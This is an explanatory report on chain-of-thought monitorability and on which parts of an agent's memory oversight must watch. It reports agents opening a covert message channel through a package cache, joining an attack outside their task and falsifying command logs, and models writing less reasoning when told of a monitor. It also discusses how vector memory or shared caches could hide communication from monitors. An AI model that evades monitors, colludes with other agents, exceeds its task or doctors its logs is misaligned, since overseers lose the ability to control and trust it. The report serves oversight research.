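Grading the text doesn't always have such a clear effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some of its training, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The effect probably depends on how much grading is done and what it rewards, so a developer can't conclude from one harmless case that the practice is safe.

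Developers have some control over this risk. They can keep the chain of thought out of the reward, test monitorability during training, and return to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls. Korbak and colleagues still advise against an absolute rule, because some ways of supervising reasoning might make models much safer while reducing monitorability only slightly. They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but the company would then have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look respectable.

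### How well models control their own reasoning text

Even if training leaves the text alone, a capable model might learn to choose what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured this ability, called CoT controllability. The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by combining questions from five standard tests with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to each sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

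The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered scores. In one open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score to less than a tenth of its original value.

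Some later results are less reassuring. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, the opposite of what happened in the small mathematics model. The effect evidently depends on the model or the training tasks. By October, Cheng had pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the same test than all current models. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test didn't exist yet.

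The UK AI Security Institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, they still have great difficulty doing this throughout reasoning that is tens of thousands of words long. The institute explicitly told the models to omit the content, and it has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use.

A model that can follow such instructions, for example by writing in lowercase, may still be unable to hide a plan, because it may be unable to leave out a step that it needs for the next one. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models. Whether the two were correlated depended on the evaluation and on whether the model had to add something, change its style or suppress something. A single controllability score is therefore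 a poor substitute for testing a monitor directly. It is mainly useful as an early warning, which is also how OpenAI describes it.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* gives two conditions that any successful monitoring must meet. The chain of thought must contain enough information about the property of interest, and the monitor must be able to extract it. The analysis uses conditional mutual information:

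$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Here *X* is the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *Y* the output, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent given a certain prompt deletes a file in half of its runs. Someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about what the agent will do. The mutual information is one bit if the chain of thought always makes the decision clear, and zero if the same text appears whether or not the agent deletes the file.

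*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, October 2026) describes a method that adds a training stage after the usual ones and rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method needs no examples labeled as good or bad. It also needs no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a particular monitor may learn to satisfy it without becoming more open.

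The training improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. In models without these problems, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

Mutual information has a weakness as a target, though. It depends on whether the text determines the output, so translating every chain of thought into a private code would not change it. The reward can therefore help with the first condition without securing the second. A model could also raise its score by stating its decision at the end of the reasoning without giving its reasons. That would be enough for a monitor that only needs to stop a bad action, but it would tell investigators little about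 why the model chose that action. The results suggest that in practice the text stayed readable enough to help monitors, probably because the models started from ordinary language.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), another October paper, compares several training methods on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning method, one model judges the reasoning during training and three others act as monitors in the tests. Without this separation, an improvement could mean only that the model had learned what its judge scores highly. It is still unknown whether any of these methods would work on a much larger model with strong control over its own text.

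### Monitorability in December 2026

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute concluded in its report *Loss of Oversight* that current oversight methods rest on foundations that are likely to erode. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were already weakening. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网, and OpenAI reported a similar decline for Astra.

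Models often take into account that someone may be watching. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. They could leave out only reasoning they didn't need to finish the task, so what fell was their propensity to write reasoning down. Tests with an announced monitor may therefore not show how much a model writes when nobody mentions one.

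The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. These are largely the cases in which the argument from necessity applies. The institute expects that monitors may come to reliably detect a narrower range of behavior from actions or written reasoning, and it sees no sign that this trend will reverse on its own.

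## Which parts of an agent's memory would a monitor have to watch?

An agent that works on a task all day may act in the evening on a conclusion it reached that morning. By then the original chain of thought has often left the context window, and the agent is working from a shorter version. To explain why the agent acted, a monitor may have to trace the conclusion back through several memory stores.

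*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's memory with two equations. Without the terms for goals and rewards, they are

$$a_t = \pi\left(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t)\right) \qquad M_{t+1} = U\left(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t\right)$$

Here π is the model, $x_t$ its input at step *t*, $a_t$ its action, $o_t$ the environment's response and $M_t$ the memory. *R* selects what the agent reads from memory. *U* determines what is written there and can also summarize, merge or delete entries. According to the survey, one bad write can affect many later steps, because what the agent reads shapes what it writes next.

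### One conclusion over a working day

Suppose an agent is repairing an online shop's payment software. It finds that the software charges some customers twice and decides to turn off automatic retries, which resend a payment if no reply arrives. The agent could store this conclusion in several common ways.

| Time | Place | Content | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Chain of thought | Slow replies lead to double charges, probably because of the retries. I checked only one payment provider. Turning retries off also fixes the failing test, and time is short. | Whatever the model computed but didn't write |
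| 12:10 | Summary of the full context | Retries caused double charges. Turned them off. Test passes. | The doubt, the single provider, the time pressure |
| 15:00 | Notes file | Keep retries off in payment code (double charges). | The test |
| 16:00 | New session | The same note, which the agent now treats as a rule | The rest of the earlier session |
| 17:00 | Message to a second agent | Remove all retries from billing. | The reason |

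The second agent follows the instruction. From then on, the shop loses a sale whenever a payment fails because of a brief network fault. The second agent's chain of thought may be completely honest and still never mention the time pressure that led to the change, so a monitor that watches only this agent would find nothing suspicious.

### Who can read each copy

At 9:40 the developer's own monitor is in the best position. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents gets the complete history, including all chains of thought, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. People outside the company often see less. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal chains of thought because it fears developers would "sanitize" the text.

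At 12:10, what a monitor can read depends on the product. OpenAI lets developers set a limit, such as 200,000 tokens, at which its server replaces older context with an encrypted item. The item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run, and OpenAI describes it as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. OpenAI also calls it a summary, which suggests that the encrypted content is ordinary text, so the opacity doesn't mean the model is reasoning in vectors. OpenAI's servers have to decrypt the item before the model can use it, but a customer who runs their own monitor can't check what the summary kept.

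Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a design in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word, and they can write their own instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. They can also run their own summarizer, whose output is an ordinary message they can read and store.

In an older default prompt, now deprecated, Anthropic told the model to write a summary of next steps, open questions, user preferences and promises made to the user that would let it resume work immediately. A summary can do that well and still be of little use to an investigator. For the agent to continue the repair, the summary has to record that retries are off, but it can omit that the agent was in a hurry when it turned them off.

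Software can also delete text without summarizing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results and old thinking blocks before the prompt reaches the model. Such a rule could remove the payment log and the 9:40 reasoning from the context but keep the agent's action.

Anyone with access to the project folder, including the user and other agents, can read the notes file. But if the agent can overwrite the file and nothing saves earlier versions, a monitor that opens it in the evening can't tell what it contained at 15:00.

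Many agents keep notes in a vector database instead. The software stores each note with a vector that represents its meaning. When the agent makes a request, the software turns that into a vector too and returns the notes whose vectors are closest. The notes are readable, but a monitor also has to track which ones the agent received, because the database alone doesn't show that. The notes closest in meaning also aren't always the most useful. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that instead estimates whether each note would improve the answer. In its tests, this greatly reduced the use of bad notes, and the model adopted none of the notes that the testers had poisoned.

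Other agents keep a very long input outside the context window and call more copies of the model on parts of it. Each copy reasons about its part and returns a short answer. As with the message at 17:00, the caller receives the conclusion without the reasoning. A monitor therefore has to keep every copy's records and track which call produced which answer.

Human review is usually the last step. As Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* points out, an agent hands over finished code with its own explanation of what it did and why, and the review tends to start from that explanation.

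### Do agents use what they store?

A notes file helps a monitor only if the agent acts on it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with stored experience from earlier tasks. They studied four memory systems with 13 language models in nine environments. The systems stored complete records of past runs, short lessons drawn from them, or both. The researchers shuffled the steps in the records, swapped in material from unrelated tasks, or replaced the lessons with meaningless characters.

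Changing the complete records usually lowered performance a lot, but changing the short lessons often made almost no difference, even in a system that stored nothing else. Removing that system's lessons lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or filler hardly did. The agents seem to have benefited more from having some text there than from its content. Larger models had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues give three causes: many lessons are too vague, models rely more on the immediate input than on what they retrieve, and some tasks need no lessons because the model can already do them.

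Success rates are a coarse measure, since an agent can change its approach and still succeed as often. The lessons were also general advice from other tasks. An agent can't replace an account balance it looked up with general knowledge, so it probably depends much more on notes that record such facts than on general advice.

Some agents follow their notes when they shouldn't. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for where they diverged.

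| Cause, according to the judge | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong note | 70 |
| It applied a valid note where the note didn't fit | 41 |
| It misused a valid note | 45 |
| It followed one note although a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any note | 171 |

Notes therefore played a part in 52% of the failures. In a simulated household, for example, one note described a task as finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The record of the run the note came from contradicted this, but the agent had only the note and failed the task.

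The two studies can both be right, even though they tested some of the same memory systems. An agent can ignore most of its notes and still occasionally follow a wrong one, and the judge looked only at failures. Its verdicts are also weaker evidence of cause than experiments that change the notes.

Lee and colleagues then linked every note to an explanation of why the run it came from had succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run, in files that the agent could read but not change. The agent's average score on eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the notes alone and 90.2 with the links. Of the tasks it normally solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% with the notes alone and 4.5% with the links. Chance accounts for many such failures, since the agent failed 9.7% of these tasks when it was run again without memory.

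Neither study tested whether notes contain the real reasons for what an agent does later, which is what a monitor most needs to know. An agent could depend completely on the note about retries even if that note left out the time pressure. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a known motive in one session and checking whether a monitor that sees only the notes and the later sessions can detect it. Without such results, a harmless-looking notes file is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was harmless.

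### Memory that nobody designed

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a store no one had meant them to use this way. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package repository, and they discovered they could leave messages for each other by creating directories in its cache. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

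A monitor that watched only the official memory would have missed these messages. To catch them, a monitor would have to cover every place where one agent can write and another can read, and developers may not know all of those places. Even the data used in the later investigation left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

The messages were hard to understand, even though they were text. Agents packed requests into long strings of capitals, abbreviations and invented names. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The agents' raw chains of thought were more helpful because they showed why agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

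The agents also tampered with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but a log is much less useful if the agent can influence what goes into it.

### Stores that nobody can read directly

All the stores described so far contain text. Taylor, of the UK AI Security Institute, notes that current systems store memories and exchange messages as text, but that future ones might use vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. In each of the following designs, the conclusion about retries could pass from one step to the next without appearing as text.

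**Cached activations.** The first agent could pass part of its KV cache, instead of a written message, to a second agent that runs the same model. The second agent would get much more than the instruction, possibly including the doubt and the time pressure. A monitor with the full text has, in principle, everything that went into an ordinary transformer's cache, so the risk is greater once the text is gone. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that sharing caches could allow worrying hidden communication while adding little opaque serial depth, so a company that reports only depth could overlook it.

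**Memory vectors.** An agent could save activations and feed them back to the model in a later session. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat less worrying than feeding vectors back at every step, because the loop is slower. But with such a store, opaque serial depth has no fixed limit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed.

**Weights that change during use.** In test-time training, the model adjusts its weights while it works through a long text. The conclusion about retries would then be spread across very many weights. Sheffield and colleagues count each such update as part of the hidden chain. They worry most about versions in which earlier training teaches the model to make updates that help later in the same task, because that training rewards the model for storing its thoughts in its weights.

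They don't count ordinary retraining between tasks, which they treat as a separate process run by the company. This makes sense for their purpose of measuring how long a model can reason out of sight. But an investigator who wants to know where the rule about retries came from would find a lesson in the weights hard to trace in either case.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that goals and values could spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memory or continued training. If the shared memory is a text file, people at least have a chance of noticing.

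### What to log, and what it costs

Taylor recommends that developers store memory as text where possible and keep enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the research organization METR asks companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

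The log for this would have to record more than the final notes. It would need every write, with the chain of thought behind it, and every read, with the exact text the agent received. An investigator could then trace the second agent's change from the message to the note, then to the summary, and then to the reasoning at 9:40. The links that Lee and colleagues built to make agents more accurate could also be used for this. The log also has to be stored somewhere the agents can't write.

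If a monitor can check only part of the material, the most useful parts are probably the original reasoning, because later copies contain less, and whatever the agent read just before a risky action, because it could have influenced that action.

Storing everything that agents write is much easier than reading it. Ten thousand agents that each produce five million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, fill roughly 200 gigabytes per day, which fits on a laptop. A person would need about 250 hours to read one agent's daily output, so companies use models as monitors. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week, and that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic with a delay of about 30 minutes. Because of that delay, a warning can arrive after the code is already in use.

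Models also make mistakes when they analyze logs. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent about $400,000 in API credits, some of it on experiments. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

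Privacy is the other main objection. A full log of an agent's memory would contain its users' code, emails and perhaps passwords, so thieves would want to steal it. Some customers therefore have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Compaction* says that, for these customers, the company doesn't store data from the compaction feature after returning the response. OpenAI offers a similar option. If the summary is encrypted, the customer may then have a copy they can't read while the provider has none. A customer could reduce the problem by saving the complete conversation before the software shortens it, but would still lack any reasoning that the provider doesn't show.

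### What companies could disclose

Outsiders often don't know which kinds of memory a company uses. Redwood Research asks AI companies to do three things:

1. Report regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning and communication their designs allow. This includes whether agents exchange vectors, whether shared memories consist of vectors, and whether agents receive parts of each other's KV caches.
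2. Publish evidence on how monitorability changes with architecture and training, and let outside experts review the unredacted results, for example every six months.
3. Publish a policy on such designs, including how the company will weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, even prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood argues that it's cheaper to give up a design early than after years of investment.

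Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, a drawback Redwood accepts. It suggests that outside checkers might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. That would work only if someone who knows the design is willing to contradict a false report.

Another objection is that competition could push companies away from readable designs. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit from readable designs, but a company that keeps them could lose to one that gets the same performance more cheaply without them. How much coordination is necessary depends on how much cheaper the unreadable designs are.

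Safety researchers disagree about whether companies should make promises about architecture or about measured monitorability. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one contributor argues that monitorability tests alone would make systems look safer than they are, and suggests a commitment based on both. Agent memory is a good reason to combine them, because a rule about architecture would allow a text store full of private abbreviations, and a test of a single session would miss a stored vector that affects the agent's behavior only a week later.

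*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

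European rules may require some reporting. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the requested evaluation of how well people can monitor a model becomes a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The code is voluntary, and the filing wouldn't necessarily cover the notes files, databases and messages of agents that other companies build with the model.
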